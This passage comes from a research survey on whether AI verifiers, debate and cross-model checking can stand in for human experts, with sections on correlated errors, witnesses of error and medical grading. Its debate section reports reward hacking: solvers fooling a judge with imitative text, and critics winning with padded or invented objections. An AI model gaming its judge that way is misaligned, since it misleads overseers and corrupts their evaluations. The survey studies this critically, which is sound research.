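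Asking one model many times helps even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 small open models 529 questions that required a rough numerical estimate. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had cancelled out, the reduction would have been at least 74%. When copies read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared stayed the same.

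*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found something similar on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least four fifths of its answers were the same, and for 48% of those questions the repeated answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate but repeated itself less, so its consistency was a somewhat better guide to whether it was right. Both models are old, but an exploratory check on newer Claude models showed the same overconfidence in the strongest one.

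### Questions that every model gets wrong

The Kish formula uses only the correlation between pairs of judges. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that for three or more models, no measure based on pairs can determine $\beta$, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that always returns an answer from one of its models, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, will get all of these questions wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$.

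A small example shows why. Two panels of three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Questions each pair gets wrong together | 8 | 8 |
| Correlation between any two models' errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Questions all three get wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Questions the majority gets wrong | 8 | 24 |

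In panel A, every shared error involves all three models. In panel B, every shared error involves exactly two, so at least one model is right on each question. Comparing the models in pairs shows no difference between the panels, and both have the same effective number of votes. But a majority vote is much more accurate than a single model in panel A and less accurate than a single model in panel B. Chen's ceiling, which is 92% for A and 100% for B, is the accuracy of a perfect method for choosing among the models' answers, and a vote's accuracy may be far below it.

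Chen measured $\beta$ for 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. The best model alone was right 83.6% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among all 67 answers would have added only 11 percentage points. The 5.2% rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and since a program did the grading, a few of the failures could be faults in the answer key. Current models would probably all fail on fewer of these problems, but they would all fail on some harder ones.

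The format of the questions also mattered. Among 130 graduate-level science questions with four options, Chen found none that every model got wrong, partly because at least one model in a large group will usually guess right. When the models had to write their own answers, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. Five models graded these answers, so the result depends on AI judges, whose reliability is itself in question. If it holds, multiple-choice tests make groups of models look safer than they are on most real work, which has no options to guess from.

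Combining models can still help if they are about equally good. Chen found that a vote among three different models of similar accuracy beat a vote among three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. When the models differed in accuracy, the weaker ones often outvoted the strongest, and on hard questions a vote among three was about 10 points less accurate than the best model alone.

### Using a verifier from another family

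*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for using a different kind of model as the verifier. The study tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and measured how much more accurate the answers accepted by the verifier were than all of the generator's answers. The improvement was smallest when a model checked its own work, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

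Training models to reason at length widened this difference. It made them better at checking other families' work, but they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family. One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model finds little more. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

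Other studies found a much smaller benefit. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.389 between models from different companies and only slightly higher, about 0.44, between models from the same company. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

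Their formula shows how this can happen. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the verifier's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces the rate at which both are wrong to 2.9%. A more accurate verifier from the same family can therefore be the better choice, though it may lose part of its advantage if its errors are also more like the generator's.

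A difference in method can reconcile these results. Lu and colleagues' verifiers read another model's solution, so familiar reasoning could persuade them, whereas Kohli's judges and Gorbett and colleagues' models each gave a verdict on the same fixed material. Developers have good reason not to let a model check its own work, but much less reason to assume that a model from a different company provides an independent check. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across Gorbett and colleagues' pairs and datasets, so it is worth measuring the particular pair on cases with known answers.

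### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between two models can be very useful, even if agreement proves little. When they give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. In the correlated example at the start of this section, the models disagree on 12.8% of questions. An expert would still have to decide which answers are right, but by reading only those questions would find 73% of the generator's mistakes. The generator would be wrong on more than half of the questions the expert read.

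*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case from software translation in which a program accepted a faulty translation without giving a warning. The researchers discovered the fault only because they tried a second model for cost reasons and it gave a different result. The paper treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and default choices, but it treats disagreement as strong evidence that something should be checked.

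The second model doesn't even need to write an answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had it read the first model's answer and measured how improbable it found each word. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently stated that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability. (The right answer is 1941.)

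On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the second model gave a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time. On some of the trivia questions, where a model is often uncertain about facts it hasn't learned, the first model's uncertainty distinguished wrong answers from right ones about as well as the second model's probabilities did, or better. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

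Comparing two models' answers doesn't reveal the errors they share. With the classifiers that Gorbett and colleagues used, disagreement revealed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. This is lower than the 73% in the example partly because a true-or-false claim has only one wrong verdict, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

They found a way to detect some of the remaining errors without human labels. Each model judges two statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the rate of shared errors. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method detected between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. It can't detect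 shared errors when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and a more coherent model will make a larger share of its errors this way.

### Whether human experts err more independently

People also make the same mistakes as one another. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers proposed having several teams write the same safety-critical program separately and using the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the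 results with a thoroughly tested reference program's.

Each program was right on more than 99% of inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. One program from California failed on 97 inputs, and one program from Virginia also failed on 94 of them.

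In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested only for an angle of 180 degrees or only for an angle of zero, when either is possible. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. If so, two experts could make the same errors without having learned anything from each other, and so could two models.

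Supporters of the voting method disputed the result, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the study. The original paper covered 27 versions of one small program, and concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted. No more than eight versions ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on every input. Few projects could afford to write a program 27 times. Asking 27 models would cost far less, but with the error correlations that Kohli found, their votes would be worth only about 2.4 independent ones.

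Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favours people because Kohli treated the majority opinion of the same annotators as the truth, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct. These were also ordinary annotators labelling sentences, so the result is weak evidence about two cardiologists who trained at the same hospital.

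Anyone deciding whether to replace an expert needs to know how often the expert and the model verifier would miss the same errors, but the studies in this section mostly compare models with other models or people with other people. Experts may make some of the same mistakes as models, because models learn from what experts have written. An expert's greatest advantage may be access to evidence that neither model has, such as a new examination of a patient.

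## Using a second model to point out errors that a person can confirm

When two models disagree, somebody has to decide which is right, and this is much easier if the second model shows what is wrong with the answer instead of just rejecting it. Suppose a model's answer is that its program sorts every list correctly, and the second model gives the list 3, 1, 2 as a counterexample. Anyone can run the program on that list to check, without understanding the code. The check works even if the second model is unreliable or shares training data with the first.

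The list 3, 1, 2 is a *witness of error*, a specific demonstration that an output is wrong, which someone can check without judging the whole output. Other examples include a failing test, a counterexample to a theorem, two sentences that contradict each other, or a cited page that says the opposite of what the report claims it does. Witnesses are probably the best reply to the claim that checking needs an expert, because the second model does the skilled work of searching for errors and a less expert person only has to confirm what it finds.

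The Jacobian conjecture in mathematics is that if a polynomial map passes a certain test, another polynomial map can undo it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, mention a recent example of an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, which Claude Fable 5 helped to find and which became public in July 2026. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find one, but a student with a computer algebra program can check it by computing a single determinant, which shows that the map passes the test, and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

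### Which claims have witnesses

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call a domain *witness-admitting* if its wrong answers have witnesses (evidence of an error) that someone can check from a short excerpt. A reader who cannot certify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether one step follows from the one before.

Some claims have a short certificate of correctness, some have only certificates of error, and some have neither:

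| Claim | What would show it is right | What would show it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These two numbers are the factors of RSA-896 | Multiplying them | Multiplying them |
| Some 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other | The 300 names | Nothing short |
| This program never crashes | Usually nothing short | An input that crashes it |
| No published study has tested this alloy above 900 °C | Nothing short | One such study |
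| This poem is more moving than that one | Nothing | Nothing |

An output that comes with a certificate of correctness doesn't need a second model to look for errors. Pointing out errors that a person can confirm is most useful when nobody can quickly confirm the claim itself, as with the claims about the program and the alloy. For the poems, a second model can only offer another opinion.

The same project can contain several of these. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, and most of the others were general proofs. Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. For the rest, a reader could do little except look for mistakes, and some contained them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to errors.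 Leech and colleagues report that 14 others had needed repairs by 10 October, which they call normal for work at the frontier.

### Surviving criticism

Marro and colleagues call an answer *critique-resilient* if none of a given group of critics can produce a valid witness against it within a fixed budget. This is weaker than correctness, because a confirmed witness proves that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one shows only that these critics didn't find an error within that budget.

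Surviving criticism is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the critics are better at finding errors. The formula in the first section gives the share of surviving answers that are wrong. If the person who confirms witnesses never accepts a false one, every right answer survives, so the true acceptance rate is 1. The true rejection rate is the critic's chance of finding a real witness in a wrong answer. If the generator is right 80% of the time and the critic finds half of the errors, 11% of the surviving answers are wrong. Adding two more critics that are equally good and find errors independently would reduce this to 3%. But if all the critics miss the same errors, it stays at 11% no matter how many are added.

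### Ranking models without an answer key

Marro and colleagues used critique-resilience to compare models on mathematics, without any trusted answers. They were thinking ahead to a time when people can no longer write hard enough questions or check the answers in full. Their protocol works like this:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for faults in both, and a single confirmed fault removes the question.
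2. A different model answers the question.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or objects to it. It can point to a specific error, or to a crucial step that is missing or too unclear to check.
4. The two models can argue about the objection for up to five turns each.
5. The models not involved in the dispute vote on whether the objection is valid. A unanimous verdict is final.
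6. If the vote is split, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decides.

Eight models took part, from the much older GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. Pairing each question with each of the other seven models gave 2,464 pairs, 1,897 of which had a valid question. The model that wrote the question accepted the answer in 1,201 of those and objected in about 620. The other models unanimously upheld 566 objections and unanimously rejected 10, so people had to judge only 44.

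The resulting ranking looks sensible, since its rank correlation with scores on three mathematics competitions was between 0.82 and 0.85. When the researchers fitted the scores using some of the questions and predicted the outcomes on the rest, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common outcome.

The researchers then replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn, to simulate people judging systems more capable than themselves. The ranking of the models' answers hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.98 to 1), even with GPT-3.5 as adjudicator. This gives little support to the idea that a weak judge is enough, because people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes, and the ranking would have been much the same whoever decided those.

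One dispute in the paper makes GPT-3.5 look less dependable. An answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator, and the model defending it admitted the mistake. The other judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 voted that it was wrong after writing that it was valid.

Marro and colleagues also tested whether finding errors is easier than avoiding them, using the stronger GPT-5.4 in place of the ground truth. GPT-5.4 judged 16% to 99% of answers correct, depending on the model that wrote them, but agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques. GPT-3.5 had the lowest score for answers and one of the highest for critiques. However, the critique scores seem to cover only cases where a model reported an error. The accompanying F1 scores are almost exactly what they would be if the data left out every case where a critic rightly found nothing wrong. If so, the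 critique scores show that the objections were usually sound, but not how many errors the critics missed.

Contradictions between surviving answers give better evidence on missed errors, because when two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. But strong models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, and the studies in the previous section found that more accurate models share more of their errors. The rate of surviving errors among the strongest models could therefore be much higher than 0.4%.

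### Looking for counterexamples in mathematics papers

Mathematicians are already using this kind of check on human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and searched for explicit counterexamples. The table gives the share of papers in each category:

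| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear, but the literal statement fails | 27.90% | 21.90% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Gehrunger writes that each counterexample "was then verified and classified by severity", but doesn't say whether people or a model did this. It would be useful to know because an explicit counterexample is often easy to confirm, but deciding that an error is major takes some understanding of the paper. For now, it seems safest to treat the 5.95% as the model's output.

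The fall in major errors is also less certain than it looks, because 1.46% of 137 papers is two papers. The earlier rate would have produced about eight, so the difference probably isn't due to chance alone. But the true rate could easily be two or three times as high as 1.46%. The evidence for the rise in papers with no counterexample is much stronger.

Gehrunger thinks that authors have probably started running AI checks and fixing the errors they find, and colleagues say they do this. Another possible cause is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments. Zhou and colleagues did find that verifiers miss more of the errors made by stronger generators. The percentages fit either explanation, so the newer papers are more reliable if authors are fixing their errors, but not if the errors are just harder to find.

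A counterexample search also can't detect an invalid proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. Detecting one requires checking the argument itself. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a more general checker from GPT-5 and ran it on published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, 54% of them mathematical.

### What false alarms cost

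Asking for a witness prevents many wrongful rejections. In the second example in the first section, the verifier rejected 150 wrong answers and 475 right ones out of 10,000. If it had to give a witness for each rejection, a person who checked them all would reinstate the 475 right answers. But the 350 wrong answers that the verifier accepted would still get through, so the error rate would only fall from 3.7% to 3.6%.

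Someone also has to check those 475 false alarms. Marro and colleagues' adjudicators spent about 90 hours ruling on 186 claims, including some from preliminary experiments. If those hours cover all the claims, each took roughly half an hour on average, even though the adjudicators had advanced degrees and could use any tool, including AI models. At that rate, checking 625 rejections would take about 310 hours, three quarters of it spent on correct answers. This is far less time than reading 10,000 answers in full would take, but even a small witness can take an expert some time to check. Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed security flaws suggests the same, since few of the reports are false alarms.

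Many objections are valid but trivial. In Gehrunger's earlier group, the model found a counterexample in 422 papers, but a major error in only 39 of them. An author may be glad to hear about every edge case, but an editor who only wants to know whether the main result holds would have to check about eleven reports to find one major error.

To discourage time-wasting, Marro and colleagues set a rule to reject critiques that contained too many separate claims, but they report that no critique broke it. The critics had only mild incentives, since nobody had trained them to win.

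### Debate before a weaker judge

Some criticisms aren't as easy to confirm as a failing test. In *debate*, two models argue about the answer and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping the exchange would break a hard question into smaller ones that the judge could answer. In their toy experiment, described in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, one model argued that an image showed a 5 and another that it showed a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. After six rounds, the judge was right 89% of the time, compared with 59% when it was given random pixels.

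Language models only later became capable enough for real tests. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models argue about a science fiction story that the judge hadn't read. With debaters trained to be persuasive, model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate. A Google DeepMind team that included Zachary Kenton then tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including university-level mathematics and science. Quanta Magazine reported that debate improved accuracy across these tasks. But according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone when the judge could see the same information as the debaters.

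When the judge in a debate can't see the source text, debaters supply evidence by quoting it, and this may be most of the benefit. This is an important limit on what such debates can show about checking AI output, because a verifier usually already has the whole output and needs help finding the errors.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this situation on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, another copy of that model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of strong model and judge, the critic raised the judge's score on a standard accuracy measure by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, a drop of 7 to 10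 percentage points. On the programming problems, a second model that argued *for* an answer didn't bring the same benefit.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%. In the rest, it mostly summarised what the debaters had said without checking it, which made the critic's evidence no more useful than an opinion.

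Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest testing, before relying on a critic, whether it spots errors better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what it says. They also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single criticism.

Human judges benefited from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. After reading a debate, 57.6% of participants chose the right statement, up from 41.3% before. Hearing from a single model that argued for one side, which researchers call *consultancy*, didn't help (51.3% were right before and 48.8% after). Still, more than two in five people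 were wrong after a debate, compared with the half who would be wrong by guessing. The debaters had at most 100 words per turn, so participants mostly had to weigh arguments instead of checking anything.

Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance.

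### When a wrong criticism wins

A model rewarded for winning arguments may learn to win them without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The model received a higher reward as solver when the judge accepted its answer, and as critic when the judge rejected the answer.

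Training with a critic worked better than training without one. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding text written to look like the judge's own, which eventually appeared in almost all of its solutions. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and with the critic it did not decline as training went on.

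But in early trials the critic also learned to write longer and longer criticisms, which won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues point out that a subtle error may need a longer explanation. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it was still rewarded for attacking them. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also found that the solver improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

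Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals don't help, but their critics hadn't been trained to win, so there was less bluffing to answer.

Ordinary software could catch invented quotations by searching the solution for the quoted words. More generally, a developer can refuse to count any objection that doesn't include something checkable. This is a good reason to ask for witnesses instead of arguments, but the method works only in domains where witnesses exist. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect where there is no objective answer.

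Adding more judges doesn't reliably help. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate. A judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of three different models, lone correct judges gave up their answer 18.7% of the time and lone wrong judges corrected theirs 25.8% of the time. This reversal could be chance with only three judges, but it was clearer in panels of seven.

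### Errors with nothing to point at

Omissions are harder for a critic to demonstrate. Suppose a report recommends a method for repairing a bridge but never mentions that the bridge stands in salt water, which will corrode the repair. Every sentence in the report may be true, so the critic can object only if it knows what is missing. The work on rubrics showed that models are often poor at listing requirements that a request only implies.

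Omissions can also mislead a judge who hears only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people questioned a single adviser and made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A second model that has read the same material can point out what the adviser left out. If the second model overlooks the same thing, the judge cannot tell that anything is missing.

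Marro and colleagues handle some omissions by making the generator justify every important step. A critic can object that a step is missing, and the generator loses if the objection holds. This is reasonable in mathematics, where people largely agree on what a complete proof contains. But the critic has to identify the right gap. If it objects that a proof is circular when the proof actually omits a case, the objection fails under the rules and the flawed answer stands. A human expert who suspected a problem could keep reading until they found it.

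In less formal work, people can often confirm an omission without knowing whether it matters. Anyone can check that a literature review doesn't mention a particular study. A critic could list every study the review leaves out, but there may be hundreds, and somebody has to know which would change the review's conclusion.

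## Medical judgements

A 56-year-old man comes to an emergency department after two hours of chest pain. His first heart tracing looks normal, and so does his first blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A model proposes to send him home with painkillers and a list of symptoms that should bring him back. Whether a second model can replace the doctor who would normally review this proposal depends on the question it has to answer:

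| Question about the discharge | What would answer it | What a second model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the proposal meet a written criterion, such as listing warning symptoms? | The proposal and the criterion | Give a verdict, often about as reliably as a physician |
| Does it follow the guideline? | The guideline and the full facts about the man | Give a verdict, if the record is complete and the guideline clearly covers him |
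| Was it right in the light of what happened later? | His health over the following weeks | Make a forecast now, and compare it with the outcome afterwards |
| Was the trade-off of risks right for him? | The size of each risk, and how much each one matters to him | Check the estimates and the arithmetic |

The four answers can differ. Troponin can take several hours to rise, so guidelines generally call for a second test when the pain began recently. The proposal meets the criterion about warning symptoms but breaks the guideline because it skips this test. If the man turns out to have a strained muscle, going home will still have done him no harm. Most studies of medical verifiers are about written criteria, and readers can easily mistake their results for answers to the other three questions.

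### Meeting a written criterion

Verifiers do well when physicians have already written down what an answer must contain. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians write 6,411 criteria for 1,536 questions and link each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or textbook. They tested their verifier, the open model gpt-oss-120b, on another model's interpretations of 159 real laboratory reports. The verifier and three senior physicians independently decided whether the interpretations met each criterion, which gave 1,296 judgements to compare.

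The verifier's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.861. The researchers also compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. These kappas averaged 0.810. The comparison is fairly even because at least two physicians agreed on the reference verdict in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues still don't conclude that the verifier is better. Its lead came partly from criteria about finding the right evidence and applying it to the patient. The correct verdict on these was often unclear, and they write that the higher values there "do not indicate an advantage of automated grading". They recommend the verifier as an approximation under this particular rubric, not as a substitute for physicians' rulings. The physicians scored higher than the verifier on only one of the six groups of criteria, which covered critical errors, the ones a hospital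 would least want a verifier to miss. They scored 0.930 against the verifier's 0.906 on an accuracy measure called macro-F1, a difference well within the margin of error.

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an LLM verifier sorted real exchanges between an AI system and surgical patients into four categories, using the same definitions as the physician reviewers. It agreed with the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852, and was neither more lenient nor stricter than the physicians overall.

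A verifier can apply a criterion faithfully even when the criterion is wrong for the patient. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 health consultations for use in Japan from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of physician-written rubrics. One, from Brazil, was about chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 sensibly told the user to call an ambulance on 119, the Japanese emergency number, and not to drive. This response scored 0.51 under a plain translation of the rubric, because the rubric required a Brazilian number and deducted points for not suggesting aspirin. It scored 0.84 under the version adapted by Japanese physicians. Of 54 responses from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling for help, and 48 met the adapted one.

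Some of the original criteria were wrong regardless of country. One criterion deducted eight points for a desirable first-aid instruction, and one rubric both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medication. Criteria can also require something that the patient doesn't need. In the laboratory study, many criteria required the response to name its source, although the prompt didn't call for one, so a correct interpretation could lose points.

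### What "correct" means when physicians disagree

Two physicians independently judged whether a model's response met each criterion in the Japanese rubrics. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria (kappa 0.51). Hisada and colleagues then had a group that included physicians settle the disagreements, and tested nine verifiers against the final labels. All nine agreed more closely with the labels than the two physicians had with each other.

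These results do not show that the verifiers were more accurate than a single physician. When two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no question, the final label matches one of their verdicts. So if the group left the agreed verdicts alone, each physician matched the final labels on 75.6% of criteria plus, on average, half of the other 24.4%, or 87.8% in total. The best verifier had a kappa of 0.70, which corresponds to matching about 85% of the labels. This comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts helped to make the labels.

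*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, can be misread in the same way. It compared 455 possible panels of three models with three licensed clinicians and chose the panel that agreed with them best. That panel's kappa with individual clinicians averaged 0.732, compared with 0.640 between clinicians. *DistressBench* does not call the panel more expert, because a majority vote of three is less noisy than a single rater's judgement. Choosing the best of 455 panels on the same labels used to score it probably raised its kappa as well.

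Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, made a more even comparison. Ten physicians judged short answers to questions from German medical flashcards, and the researchers compared each physician with the consensus of the others. The physicians came out slightly ahead of the best of nine verifiers:

| Study | Physicians' kappa | Verifier's kappa | How even the comparison is |
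|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.86 | Fairly even: both against a group verdict |
| Philipp and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.69 | Fairly even: both against a group verdict |
| *DistressBench* | 0.64 | 0.73 | Uneven: clinicians one against one, verifiers as a panel |
| Hisada and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.70 | Uneven: physicians one against one, verifier against settled labels |

The verifiers had large leads over physicians only in the uneven comparisons, and the two groups were close in the other two. A current model seems to be roughly as good as one more physician at applying criteria that someone else has written.

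When physicians agree only three quarters of the time, it isn't obvious what a verifier should match. Some disagreements occur because one physician overlooked a sentence, and a second look would settle them. Others come from the wording of the criterion. If it requires "clear advice on when to seek help", one physician may accept "come back if it gets worse" and another may want the symptoms named. A more precisely worded criterion would remove most disagreements of this second kind.

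Physicians sometimes disagree about the medicine itself, and the final label then records whose view prevailed. A verifier that matched every such label would have learned to predict the decisions of the people who chose them. This is useful to a hospital that wants its own policy applied consistently, but it doesn't show that the policy is right. A physician from another hospital could disagree with the verifier without being mistaken.

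### Following the guideline

Guidelines leave less room for disagreement. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model played a patient who kept asking for something the guidelines advise against, such as a brain scan for an ordinary migraine or opioids for new back pain. Another model played the doctor, and three more models judged the finished conversation by majority vote. Two emergency physicians rated 95 of the conversations without knowing the panel's verdicts.

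The panel agreed with each of the two physicians on whether the doctor model gave in (kappas of 0.957 and 0.936) at least as closely as the physicians agreed with each other (0.936). Raters could also choose "avoidance", for a doctor model that never gave a clear answer. One physician used this label for 5 of the 95 conversations and the other for 10, but the panel never used it. The panel apparently labelled most of these conversations as appropriate refusals, a label it gave to 55.8% of all conversations and the physicians gave to 49.5% and 44.2%.

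One of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 7.4% of conversations as avoidance, but the other two never used that label and outvoted it. The voting rule therefore hid a problem that one model had detected. Peng and colleagues correctly point out that their main results don't depend on this label, but it would matter a great deal for the man with chest pain. If he asks whether he can go home and gets only general remarks about heart health, he may leave, and a verifier like this panel would probably record that the model had handled him properly.

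Judging whether the doctor model gave in, on which agreement was high, was also an easier task than it sounds. The researchers had decided in advance that the scan or drug was wrong for the patient, so the raters only had to read whether the model agreed to it. In practice, someone has to work out whether the guideline covers the patient. The physicians in the laboratory study agreed least on this kind of criterion, with individual kappas between 0.48 and 0.69. The verifier's kappa on it was 0.697, but the standard used for comparison was itself inconsistent.

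### Judging the whole answer

Agreement gets worse when raters have to judge overall quality. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from July 2026. Shi and colleagues had more than 400 physicians rate models' answers about real patients, and the physicians' ratings differed substantially from AI evaluators' ratings. Williams and colleagues compared five model judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little, as one would expect from models that share errors.

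These differences are evidence against the claim that a verifier's verdict can replace a physician's, because a hospital that made the switch would get different answers. They don't show who was right, since neither group's ratings are the ground truth.

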